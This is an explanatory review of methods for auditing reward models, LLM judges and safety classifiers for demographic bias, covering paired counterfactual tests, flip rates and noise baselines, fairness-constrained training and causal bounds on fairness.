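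In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.2 for Buddhists and followers of folk religions. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.0, compared with −5.6 for men and −5.5 for women. The questions were the same for every group, which removes one problem of the first test. But the answers can differ in opinion, tone and quality, and GPT-4o may have relied on stereotypes, so a low score for its imitation of a Buddhist is weak evidence about how the reward model would score what Buddhists write.

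None of these audits carried out abduction, so none inferred a particular writer's background and used it to work out what that writer would have produced. Mire and colleagues and Yang compared translated or edited pairs. Demir and colleagues compared prompts edited to change one demographic word. Song and colleagues compared groups whose texts differed in many ways. Li and colleagues also compared groups, then compared answers that a language model had made up for each group.

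This omission matters little for the answers. A language model usually writes them, and it has no upbringing that could have been different, so changing the dialect of its answer is a well-defined edit. The omission matters more for prompts because people write them, and a user from another community might have asked for something else or given less detail. Translating the existing prompt misses any effect of those differences.

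### Training against the test

Several teams have tried to train reward models so that they pass such tests. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness constraint to the usual loss. An automatic procedure raises the penalty for as long as the model violates the constraint. They offer three constraints, based on demographic parity, equalized odds and what they call counterfactual fairness. The last requires

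E[ p | S = i, U = k ] = E[ p | S = j, U = k ]

for all groups i and j and every value k. Here p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice, S is the protected attribute, and U is an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age when the model gives educational advice.

This definition shares little with Kusner and colleagues' definition except the name. It contains no causal model and compares different people, so it is demographic parity within each level of U. A reward model could satisfy it by scoring women's prompts too low on one topic and too high on another.

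Choi and colleagues tested the constraints on questions that give too little information to answer, where a biased model relies on stereotypes. With a small Gemma model, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 10.6 under the constraint they call "counterfactual", and to 6.8 under demographic parity. With two other small models, the counterfactual constraint reduced bias most, from 11.9 to 9.0 and from 11.4 to 8.0. Accuracy on these questions fell by one point at most, and for one model it rose by almost four.

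It is unclear how much of the improvement the constraints caused. The starting figures come from the original language models answering alone, while in the constrained versions a newly trained reward model picked the answer. A reward model trained on the same data without a constraint would have been a better baseline. Choi and colleagues included an unconstrained classifier in an experiment on census data. The "counterfactual" constraint reduced the gap it targets from 0.062 to 0.042 in that experiment, but the unconstrained figure had a standard deviation of 0.021.

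Li and colleagues' method, FaRM, acts directly on pairs of answers. It takes GPT-4o's answers to one question in the voices of two groups and fine-tunes the reward model to minimise

(1 − λ) · E[ ( r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) )² ] + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term penalizes differences between the two scores, and the second keeps the model's parameters θ close to their original values θ₀. With λ = 0, a model that gives every text the same score would satisfy the objective perfectly.

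On questions held out of training, the average squared difference fell from 2.67 to 0.45 for a Llama reward model and from 0.53 to 0.08 for a Gemma one. But multiplying every score by 0.4 would shrink the differences about as much without changing any rankings. The gaps in agreement with PRISM participants are better evidence because they depend only on rankings. Averaged over the nine attributes, these gaps fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points for the Llama model and from 5.9 to 3.4 for the Gemma one.

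Average accuracy on four categories of test also fell, from 91% to 82% for the Llama model and from 65% to 61% for the Gemma model. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from worse grading overall, since a reward model that ranked answers at random would agree with every group about half the time and have almost no gap between groups. But Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the model had served badly and sometimes fell slightly for others, which suggests that worse grading is not the whole explanation.

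### Training without a list of spurious attributes

The methods above require somebody to decide in advance which attributes a reward model should ignore. Srivastava and colleagues instead specify which qualities should count. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of answers that are attached to an unrelated question and labeled "tie". Because neither answer addresses that question, the reward model learns that differences in length or style should not decide between them. The researchers keep only the extra examples that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

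The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The reward model therefore ranks answers better, but RewardBench accuracy does not measure whether it treats groups alike. If the language model's list of qualities includes a professional tone, and the model's "worse" versions contain features of African American Language, the additional training would strengthen a penalty for the dialect.

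*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a method that splits the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response, a list of numbers, into two parts. One part, zᶜ, should contain what makes an answer good, and the other, zⁿᶜ, should contain irrelevant features such as length. Only zᶜ affects the score. An additional component is trained to predict the annotators' choices from zⁿᶜ, while the rest of the network is trained to make those predictions fail. Another component has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the network cannot discard information.

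This procedure does not identify length as irrelevant. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, and training would push information about length out of zⁿᶜ and possibly into zᶜ, where it affects the score. A penalty on the amount of information in zᶜ works against this, but it also applies to information about accuracy. The paper nevertheless reports less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. Dialect would be a harder case if annotators consistently marked it down, because training would then treat it like a real cause of quality.

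### Passing only the edits used in training

Wang and colleagues penalise a reward model when its scores are distributed differently for texts with different values of an attribute. For length, they sort responses into bins and compare the scores in every pair of bins. They chose this approach partly because counterfactual texts are hard to make. They note that it isn't obvious how to turn a response of length 100 into the same response at length 50.

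The penalty can remove useful information along with the bias. In one experiment, all the positive reviews in the training data mentioned a particular topic. On restaurant reviews that mentioned prices, the penalty reduced the resulting bias from 18.9 to 0.5, and accuracy rose sharply. But on film reviews that mentioned the topic, applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced accuracy from 72–76% to 56–61%. Guessing would give about 50%.

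A more basic worry is that training removes only the reactions it targets. Wang and colleagues' sycophancy test counted only the exact phrase inserted into the training data, so a language model could pass while opening every answer with a different one, such as "Good point". Li and colleagues' held-out questions have a similar limitation, since GPT-4o wrote the answers for both training and testing. Their results on PRISM, which come from real participants, partly answer this objection.

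Wang and colleagues' experiment on discrimination partly tests whether training on explicit demographic terms also reduces bias from implicit cues. The training examples contained demographic terms, which the researchers grouped into 60 bins. With separate penalties for preferred and rejected responses, the effect of gender on the trained language model fell from 0.032 to 0.008 when prompts stated a person's gender, but the model's gender bias got worse when prompts only implied it. One would expect this if the model had only learned to ignore certain words. However, with a single overall penalty, the effect fell to 0.009 for stated gender and from 0.181 to 0.070 for implied gender, so training on explicit terms can sometimes reduce bias from implicit cues too.

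A developer can check for this problem by keeping one kind of edit out of training. For dialect, that could mean training on rule-based translations and testing on pairs that speakers wrote. Mire and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of pairs matters. Eleven of the reward models they tested scored machine-translated dialect lower than the mainstream text, but scored tweets in the dialect higher than their mainstream versions. If a developer closed the first gap by raising the score of every text with dialect features, the second gap would grow.

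## What have paired tests found in judges and safety classifiers?

A reward model returns a score, but many judges and most safety classifiers return a verdict, such as pass or fail. Audits of these graders usually report how often the verdict changes when a name, dialect or other attribute is changed. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because verdicts also change after typing errors and other edits unrelated to fairness.

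### Flip rates and average shifts

Suppose an auditor gives a judge n texts, each in a version 0 and a version 1. Let Rᵢ₀ and Rᵢ₁ be the two scores of text i, and Yᵢ₀ and Yᵢ₁ the two verdicts. The usual summaries are

average shift = (1/n) Σ ( Rᵢ₁ − Rᵢ₀ )
average absolute difference = (1/n) Σ | Rᵢ₁ − Rᵢ₀ |
flip rate = (number of texts with Yᵢ₁ ≠ Yᵢ₀) / n

The table applies them to eight cover letters that a judge scores under two names. A letter passes at 65.

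| Letter | Score as Emily | Score as Lakisha | Shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 62 | −4 | Flips |
| 2 | 67 | 63 | −4 | Flips |
| 3 | 62 | 66 | +4 | Flips |
| 4 | 63 | 67 | +4 | Flips |
| 5 | 80 | 76 | −4 | Pass both times |
| 6 | 50 | 54 | +4 | Fail both times |
| 7 | 90 | 90 | 0 | Pass both times |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Fail both times |

The average shift is 0, so neither name scores higher on average. But the average absolute difference is 3 points and the flip rate is 50%, so half of the applicants would get a different result under the other name.

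The flip rate depends on how many scores lie near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 78, only letter 5 would flip, even though changing the name would shift the scores just as much.

A flip rate also doesn't show which name the judge favours, so the auditor should count the flips in each direction. If the name had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of 20 to 2 would be strong evidence that the judge favours one name, but the table's split of 2 to 2 is no evidence of that.

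### Grading contact-centre staff

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, researchers at the company Observe.AI tested 18 language models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each call, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and wrote coaching notes. The researchers varied 13 features of the employee, the call or the employee's style, which they thought should not affect the answers. The table gives flip rates for most of these features, averaged over the models.

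| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same transcript, run again) | 3.8% |
| Ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
| Religion, by name only | 6.3% |
| Gender, by name and pronouns | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Record of past scores | 9.0% |
| Religion, by name and expressions such as "Inshallah" | 9.2% |
| Description of the customer | 9.6% |
| Ethnicity, by name and words such as "Gracias" | 9.7% |
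| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The coaching notes had the largest effect. New advice can reasonably build on old advice, but a note that someone "needs more empathy" is irrelevant to whether they greeted this customer.

Some of these percentages understate how many employees an attribute could affect. For ethnicity, the researchers used six groups and averaged the flip rate over all 15 pairs. If one of a transcript's six versions gets a different verdict from the rest, 5 of the 15 pairs disagree. A flip rate of 6% could therefore mean that 18% of transcripts get a different verdict for at least one group.

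The language cues raised the flip rate for ethnicity from 6.0% to 9.7%, which the researchers attribute to implicit bias. Alternatively, adding any words to a transcript may change verdicts. The researchers also added irrelevant details about the call, such as the time and the weather. These details moved confidence scores by 4.8 points on average, compared with 4.1 for gender and 4.7 for ethnicity by name only, so the names affected confidence no more than the irrelevant details did. Names with language cues moved confidence by 10.3 points, so that effect is more likely to be real.

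Individual models had flip rates from 5.4% (Claude 4 Sonnet) to 13.0% (Llama 3.2 3B). Accuracy did not predict flip rates well. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of GPT-5 mini answered 79% and 81% of questions correctly, but their flip rates were 10.6% and 6.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet may rank too well because the researchers also used it to check that each edit preserved the meaning. It rejected 20% of the edits for ethnicity and religion, presumably ones it was sensitive to.

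Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Across eight models, the change in flip rate ranged from an increase of 0.3 percentage points to a decrease of 4.2 percentage points.

### Names, credentials and phrasing

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 language models on short case descriptions from ten fields, including hiring, lending and finance. To vary demographic cues, they changed James Smith to Jamal Washington. To vary authority, they attributed a rating to a retail investor's blog instead of JP Morgan's top analyst. To vary framing, they replaced "95% of patients survived" with the statement that 5% died. On average, verdicts flipped 2.2% of the time for demographic cues, 5.8% for authority and 5.0% for framing.

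They also made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of the verdicts flipped. The average flip rate for framing is no higher than this noise level, and the average for authority is less than a percentage point above it. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing biases are more widespread than demographic bias, but finance accounts for much of the difference. Flip rates in finance were 22.6% for authority and 20.4% for framing, compared with averages of 3.9% and 3.3% in the other nine fields. Only three of the 30 combinations of field and type of change have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 5%: authority in finance, framing in finance, and authority in hiring (10.9%).

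Even the result for authority in finance is not clearly a bias, since a leading analyst's opinion may be better evidence than a blogger's. Framing is a clearer test of bias, because a 95% survival rate and a 5% death rate are the same fact.

Oddly, swapping a name changed fewer verdicts than swapping a synonym, probably because one baseline does not suit every model. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its verdicts across all three kinds of change, so its noise is probably well below 5%. Each model needs its own baseline, because a shared one would hide a real effect in a model that never flipped on the control pairs but flipped on 4% of the name swaps.

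Verdicts flipped more often when the descriptions were based on real cases. Basu and Chakraborty took defendants' records from data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and asked GPT-5.2 to judge them. Changing the defendant's name or race flipped 7.5% of 200 verdicts. The confidence interval, 4.6% to 12.0%, still includes the baseline.

Most models' flip rates fell when the model only extracted facts, such as a borrower's level of debt, and the decision followed a fixed rubric. The rate for Kimi K2.5 fell from 5.5% to zero, but the rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a rubric is good, since a rubric that approved everyone would have a flip rate of zero.

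### How many verdicts does noise change?

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, measured how harmless edits affect judges' verdicts. They gave four judges 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and asked whether each response picked the first person, the second or neither. They then added noise and asked again. When roughly a quarter of the words had typing errors, Gemma 4 12B changed 1.2% of its verdicts, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7%, Qwen3 8B changed 4.0% and Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7%.

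Llama always chose its most likely answer, so running the same text twice would have shown no noise, yet typing errors changed more than a tenth of its verdicts. Repeat runs can therefore miss sensitivity to wording, and they were the only baseline in the contact-centre audit. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its verdict on an identical transcript but did so in 10.6% of edited pairs. The researchers class it as consistent but biased, though it may instead be reacting to any change of wording.

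Noise can also look like bias in one direction. After typing errors, Llama switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and in the opposite direction only twice. GPT-5.4 made these switches 30 and 24 times, a difference compatible with chance. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to weigh the whole response to answer "neither", while a fragment left intact by the errors can be enough to suggest a person. A platform that used a judge like Llama to look for stereotypes would find more of them in posts by people who make more typing errors.

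How often noise changed the judges' answers depended on the subject. With several kinds of noise combined, the four judges together switched from answering "neither" to choosing a person 102 times on questions about religion and 39 times on questions about gender. A baseline measured on gender would therefore be too low for a test of religion.

In another condition, Ryu and colleagues added informal spelling and ended sentences with particles from Singaporean, Indian or West African English. 12.0% of Llama's verdicts changed, compared with 10.6% when the endings were fillers such as "lol". An auditor testing a dialect could use informal spelling as a control to see whether the judge reacts to the dialect or to any departure from edited English. Even in the second case, people who write in the dialect are worse off if the judge treats it as badly as typing errors.

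### What would a sound test include?

The first control is to run the judge more than once on the same text. If the judge passes a text with probability p on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. Verdicts on borderline texts therefore flip often without any edit, so the baseline flip rate has to come from the same texts as the test.

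The second control is an irrelevant edit of the same size in the same place. Basu and Chakraborty propose 20 random word substitutions for each case. A case counts as a win if the verdict flips under the swap that is being tested and the random edits do not all flip it. They call an effect systematic if more than 55% of cases are wins. This cannot work as defined, because a case that does not flip cannot be a win. The share of wins can never exceed the flip rate, which was below 23% in every field. A simple subtraction avoids the problem:

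excess flip rate = (1/n) Σ ( dᵢ − cᵢ )

Here dᵢ is 1 if the tested swap flips case i and 0 if it doesn't, and cᵢ is the share of the random edits that flip it. If the swap flips 9% of cases and the random edits flip 6%, the excess is 3 percentage points. Random substitutions may also damage a text's meaning, so another name from the same group is a better control for a name swap.

Large audits also need a correction for the number of comparisons. Basu and Chakraborty's design has 330 of them (30 combinations for each of 11 models), so testing each at the 5% level could produce about 16 false alarms. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

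p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 · i / K

That result and all those before it count as findings. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false findings at or below 5%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small samples even less informative. Each model judged only ten cases per combination, so for one combination to be the only significant result after correction, it would need five flips out of ten against a 5% baseline. Basu and Chakraborty say that 50 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true flip rate of 10%. With an exact test, 50 cases give only about a 38% chance, even before correction, and reaching 80% takes roughly 150 cases.

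Cases also have to be independent. Ryu and colleagues' 3,822 responses came from only 42 questions, each repeated with different names, so a few odd questions could have produced the whole effect. To check this, they counted results by question. With combined noise, Llama moved towards naming a person more often than away from it on 41 of the 42 questions and tied on the other.

### Separating bias from plain error

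A judge can prefer the wrong answer because of an irrelevant cue, or because it can't identify the better one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, try to separate these causes with JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of bias, including length, flattery, order of presentation, gender and race. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared, added an irrelevant cue, and used a strong model to remove cases where the cue had changed which answer was better. They count only cases that the judge got right before the edit. If a judge ranked 80 of 100 pairs correctly and the cue turned 20 of those into errors, its bias would be 25%.

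This leaves out pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, but it does not remove noise. A judge that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random would appear to have a 10% bias of every kind, so the benchmark needs a control edit, like any other paired test. Counting only verdicts that were correct at first also hides cases where the cue turns a wrong verdict into a correct one. Zhou and colleagues tested 11 judges that write out their verdicts and 7 that return only a score, and found significant biases in both kinds.

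*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) takes a different approach and compares a judge's confidence with people's preferences. Let f(X) be the judge's confidence that the first of two answers is better, and let Y be 1 if a person prefers the first answer. The bias for a group of cases g is the largest value, over all bands of confidence I, of

| E[ Y − f(X) | X in g, f(X) in I ] |

Suppose g contains the pairs in which the first answer is longer. The judge's confidence in the first answer is 80% for half of these pairs and 60% for the other half, while people prefer the first answer 70% of the time in both halves. The average confidence matches the average preference, but checking each confidence level separately shows errors of ten percentage points in opposite directions. This check is still a group comparison, which the paper contrasts with tests that swap something within a case. It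 needs human preferences, and it cannot show whether length decided a particular verdict.

### What happens inside a biased judge?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, searched the judges' internal activations (the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads) for the cause of biased scores. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. They compared the activations with and without the cue in cases where the score had clearly changed. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, which depended on the type of cue.

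To test whether these directions affect scores, the researchers added a multiple of one to the activations at a single layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction and α sets the size of the change. The judge scored clean answers as though the cue were present when α was positive, and scored answers with the cue much as it had scored the originals when α was negative. Random directions of the same length, which serve as a control in the same way as an irrelevant edit of equal size, had about a tenth of the effect.

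On three held-out sets of questions, the activations also helped predict which scores a cue would lower. Given one lowered score and one unaffected score, a predictor that used the activations identified the lowered one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text.

This is better evidence of a mechanism than a flip rate, but it is weak evidence about race or gender. The cue for social identity could be a note that an extremist had written the answer, and a judge might react differently to a name. Xu and colleagues also point out that pushing activations along a direction can change scores even if the judge does not normally use that direction.

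### Toxicity and safety classifiers

Similar concerns arose about toxicity classifiers before language models were commonly used as judges. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that Dixon and colleagues and Borkan and colleagues found that classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments more often when they contained words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Jewish". Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English (another name for African American Language) were correlated with toxicity labels in the data. According to Ryu and colleagues' summary of this literature, classifiers flagged the dialect as offensive up to twice as often.

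False-positive rates, like equalized odds, can hide bias that is already in the labels. A classifier that exactly repeated the annotators' mistakes would have a measured false-positive rate of zero.

Commercial moderation services have related problems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that avoided explicit terms, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. A classifier that relies on group words would make both kinds of error, and raising its threshold would reduce wrongful flags but miss more hate speech.

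In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) compared the rates at which four closed classifiers flagged comments about different groups. The gaps were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's classifier had larger gaps than the other three. But this is a test of demographic parity, and comments about one group may be toxic more often than comments about another. Google's classifier came out as the fairest, but its gaps were close to those of a baseline that flagged comments at random, which satisfies parity but is useless for moderation. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could make the gaps larger or smaller.

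Newer models still misjudge reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared human judgments of such language with the judgments of general language models and dedicated safety classifiers, including ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Agreement was close to chance and often below it. Whether a model was general or dedicated did not explain the differences between systems. The paper concludes that the errors disproportionately affect Black users.

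A paired test that changes only the author's recorded race can miss this harm. Whether a reclaimed slur is hateful can depend on who writes it, but a classifier that reads only the text has no information about the author. Its output would never change, so it would pass the test perfectly while still blocking Black users for a usage that is part of how some of them write. A test that also changed the text to reflect the author's different background would reveal the difference, because the same person might then not have used the word.

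### False positives and paired flips

False-positive rates and flip rates are easy to compare if an auditor runs both tests on the same harmless texts. Let b be the number of texts that the classifier blocks only in dialect and c the number it blocks only in standard English. Then

gap in false-positive rates = (b − c) / n
flip rate = (b + c) / n

Suppose the classifier blocks 80 of 1,000 harmless texts in dialect and 50 of the same texts in standard English, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the 80 include all 50 texts blocked in standard English, only 30 verdicts flip, a rate of 3%. If no text is blocked in both versions, 130 verdicts flip, a rate of 13%. The gap and the flip rate are both worth reporting, because the gap measures the extra burden on people who write in the dialect, while the flip rate measures how many decisions depend on the dialect.

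Published figures do not yet allow this comparison for a single system. Achara and Chhabra measured group gaps in dedicated classifiers, while Basu and Chakraborty measured flips in general language models. The models' decisions on removing content changed in 4.7% of demographic swaps, close to their noise baseline. The test did not record whether the decisions were correct, so it gives no false-positive rates.

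### Monitoring decisions after release

The tests above use a fixed set of texts, but a classifier in use meets texts that nobody tested. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, propose a check that runs with every decision. A developer first trains a second model, S, to predict the protected attribute from the same inputs x that the classifier F receives. The prediction sensitivity is then

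PS(x) = Σⱼ | ∂S/∂xⱼ | · | ∂F/∂xⱼ |

Each term is large only if a small change in input j would affect both the predicted group and the classifier's output. Suppose one more dialect feature would raise S by 0.3 and F by 0.2, while extra length would raise F by 0.5 and leave S unchanged. The sensitivity is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.06. If only length affected F, the sensitivity would be zero.

Before release, the developer records the average sensitivity on test data. After release, a monitor flags any decision with a much higher sensitivity, and the case goes to a person or gets a default decision. Training S requires people's protected attributes, but running the monitor does not. This is useful for a safety classifier, which seldom has data on a user's race or gender.

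Maughan and colleagues accept that the method can raise false alarms, because S learns correlations that may not be causal. They expect no missed cases as long as S captures the correlations with the attribute and the gradients are informative. The red-car example shows how both errors can occur. The inputs are the preference for red cars, X, and race, A. The predictor 2X − 2A is counterfactually fair, and 1.6X is not. If S predicts race directly from the input A, its gradient is 0 for X and 1 for A, so the fair predictor has a sensitivity of 2 and the unfair one 0. If the developer hides A from S, only the gradients for X count, and both sensitivities are positive. The fair predictor's is still higher, because its coefficient on X is larger (2 against 1.6) and its correction for race drops out of the sum.

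The method is therefore better for choosing which decisions to inspect more closely than for testing counterfactual fairness. A monitor could flag texts with high sensitivity and run a paired test on them, with its own control edits, before anyone acts on the verdict. Calculating the gradients requires access to the classifier's internals, so the developer can run this monitor but an outside auditor usually cannot.

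## What can be concluded when the causal graph is unknown?

Nobody has a reliable causal model of how a writer's group shapes ordinary writing. An auditor can still draw some conclusions, but which ones depends on what is missing.

### What an auditor may not know

The auditor may not know which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Suppose school essays about family life contain more dialect than essays about science. The topic may influence the dialect, or teachers may steer students who write in dialect towards topics like family life. Both graphs fit the same data, but only in the second should the topic change when the auditor changes the dialect.

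Even if everyone agrees on the arrows in the causal graph, the equations behind them may be unknown. For example, we might know that a writer's group affects formality and that formality affects the grade, but not how large the first effect is or whether it is the same for every writer.

Or there may be an unobserved common cause. The region where a family lives is associated with its race and affects how the children write, so part of the difference in formality between two racial groups could come from region.

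Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Bhadane and colleagues show how little ordinary records can settle about the Berkeley admissions by comparing four definitions of fairness: (1) the causal graph has no arrow from sex to admission, (2) no applicant's result would change with their sex if their department stayed the same, (3) average results would not change with sex if departments stayed the same, and (4) admission rates for men and women are equal within each department. If there are no hidden common causes, the four definitions allow exactly the same admissions data, so a university that passes a test of the fourth may still violate the second.

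### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose an experimenter could assign people to groups at random from birth and then have a grader assess their writing. In group 0, 60% pass, and in group 1, 50% do. With enough people, this shows that the average effect of belonging to group 1 is to lower the pass rate by 10 percentage points. It does not show how many people's results depend on their group, because each person has grown up in only one.

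Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, describe the possibilities as response functions, which say what would happen to a person under each value of the attribute. With two groups and two results there are four, which match Fawkes and Evans' four types of people. Let a be the share who would pass in either group, b and c the shares who would pass only in group 0 and only in group 1, and d the share who would fail in both. The experiment shows that

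a + b = 0.6
a + c = 0.5
a + b + c + d = 1

The share whose result would change is b + c = 1.1 − 2a. Since c cannot be negative, a is at most 0.5. Since d = a − 0.1 cannot be negative either, a is at least 0.1. The share therefore lies between 10% and 90%. For any pass rates p₀ and p₁, the limits are

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ b + c ≤ min( p₀ + p₁, 2 − p₀ − p₁ )

The same uncertainty applies to individual complaints. In group 1, 50% of people failed, and between 10% and 50% of all people would pass only in group 0. The chance that someone who failed in group 1 would have passed in group 0 is therefore between 20% and 100%.

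Testing more people would not narrow the range, but splitting them into subgroups might. Suppose half of the texts are maths answers, with pass rates of 90% and 80%, and half are personal advice, with pass rates of 30% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but the share of changed results is now between 10% and 30% for maths and between 10% and 50% for advice, or between 10% and 40% overall. Assuming that nobody would do better in group 1 narrows the overall share to exactly 10%. But the experiment cannot confirm that assumption, and a grader that rewards dialect in some essays and penalises it in others would violate it.

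Silva's correlation ρ describes the same gap for scores. The paper that introduced counterfactual fairness treats structural equations as provisional conjectures, and Silva quotes its warning that even experiments on every variable generally cannot refute one.

### Bounds from a known graph

Wu and colleagues extend the calculation to graphs with several variables. Every variable gets its own set of response functions, and the unknowns are the shares of people with each combination of these functions. They then look for the smallest and largest effects possible when the shares reproduce the observed data, add up to 1 and are not negative. Because the effect and these conditions are linear in the shares, standard software can find both extremes exactly. The graph has to be known, but it may include hidden common causes, and the equations can have any form.

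The auditor also chooses a tolerance, say 10 percentage points. If the whole range lies within the tolerance, the decision is fair. If the whole range lies beyond it on one side, the decision is unfair. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the decision is fair.

Wu and colleagues tried this on simulated data with a hidden common cause, for four kinds of people. All four ranges were 100 percentage points wide, the maximum possible. One ran from −45 to +55 points, where the true effect was +15. That range would result if 45% of these people received the favourable decision and the data allowed any rate from 0% to 100% in the counterfactual world. In a second simulation, without hidden common causes, the ranges were much narrower. For one kind of person the effect was between 13 and 28 points, which is clearly unfair, and for another it was between −8 and −2 points, which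 is within the tolerance. The other two cases were inconclusive.

The method is also hard to apply to graders of text, because the number of response functions grows very quickly with the number of causes. A pass-or-fail decision has 4 response functions with one yes-or-no cause, 2⁸ = 256 with three, and 2¹⁰²⁴ with ten. An auditor would therefore have to reduce each essay to a few coarse features, such as whether it contains dialect and whether it is long, and the bounds would then apply only to that description of the essay.

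### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Wu and colleagues allow a hidden cause of any strength, which is why their ranges can be so wide. Sensitivity analysis instead measures how strong the hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the cover letter example, the applicant would have passed if belonging to the group lowers formality by at least 5 points, and the gap between group averages suggests that it lowers it by 10. The auditor can therefore report that the applicant would have passed unless region explains more than half of the gap. People who know the region can then debate whether it could plausibly explain that much.

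*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to predictors built to be counterfactually fair. In its law-school example, race affects earlier grades and the entrance exam score, and the grades also affect the score. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the causal model on the assumption that there is no hidden common cause, and train a fair predictor on the residuals.
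2. Fit the model again, this time assuming that a hidden cause gives the residuals a correlation of p.
3. Use the second model to calculate each student's counterfactual grades and exam score.
4. Give the predictor from step 1 the actual and the counterfactual data, and average the squared differences between its predictions.

With more than two variables, a computer searches correlations up to a chosen size for the most damaging combination. Kilbertus and colleagues applied this search to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. They predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute.

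In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations and then changed little over most of the range. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump in the law-school results comes from a slightly wrong model, not from the confounding. The fair predictors had lower unfairness scores than two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding plotted. But this comparison is uneven, because the paper measured an ordinary predictor's unfairness as the distance between its predictions and the fair predictor's, not as the difference between its predictions for a student and for the student's counterfactual.

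The test is also narrower than its title suggests. The hidden cause in the law-school example affects grades and exam scores but not race. If all the effects were linear, such a cause would do no harm, because the differences between racial groups would still equal the total effect of race on each score, and the residuals would still be free of that effect. The analysis therefore detects only harm from non-linear effects. It does not cover a hidden cause such as region, which is linked to race itself and seems a more pressing worry for auditors.

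### Several plausible models

Experts who can't agree on one causal model may still be willing to name a few. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues train a predictor to be roughly fair under all of them. Under each model, changing the attribute may move the prediction by at most ε. If the model leaves the counterfactual uncertain, this limit must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

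Russell and colleagues settle for approximate fairness because exact fairness under several models leaves very little to predict from. Suppose one expert thinks that group membership lowers a writer's formality by 10 points, and another thinks it lowers it by 4. Adding 10 points to the formality of every letter from the group makes the judge exactly fair under the first model, and the cover letter's author gets 67.5 in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. Under the second model, the same author outside the group would have written at a formality of 59 and scored 64.5, so the corrected score is 3 points too high. Adding 7 points instead gives the author 66, which is off by 1.5 points under each model. To be exactly fair under both, the judge would have to ignore formality. Russell and colleagues point out that with enough different models, only a predictor that gives everyone the same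 result is fair under all of them.

They tested the method on law-school grades and on reoffending, with two causal models each, and chose settings that met the condition for 95% of the people in the data. Accuracy fell as they tightened ε. In the reoffending data, the predictors still did much better than a constant one when δ was small. The method helps a developer, but it offers no protection if the true causal model is not among those listed.

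An auditor can also use the same list to report the verdict under each model. The two experts disagree about the cover letter, since 67.5 is a pass and 64.5 is not. A complaint that succeeds under every model on the list is much stronger than one that succeeds only under the model the auditor prefers.

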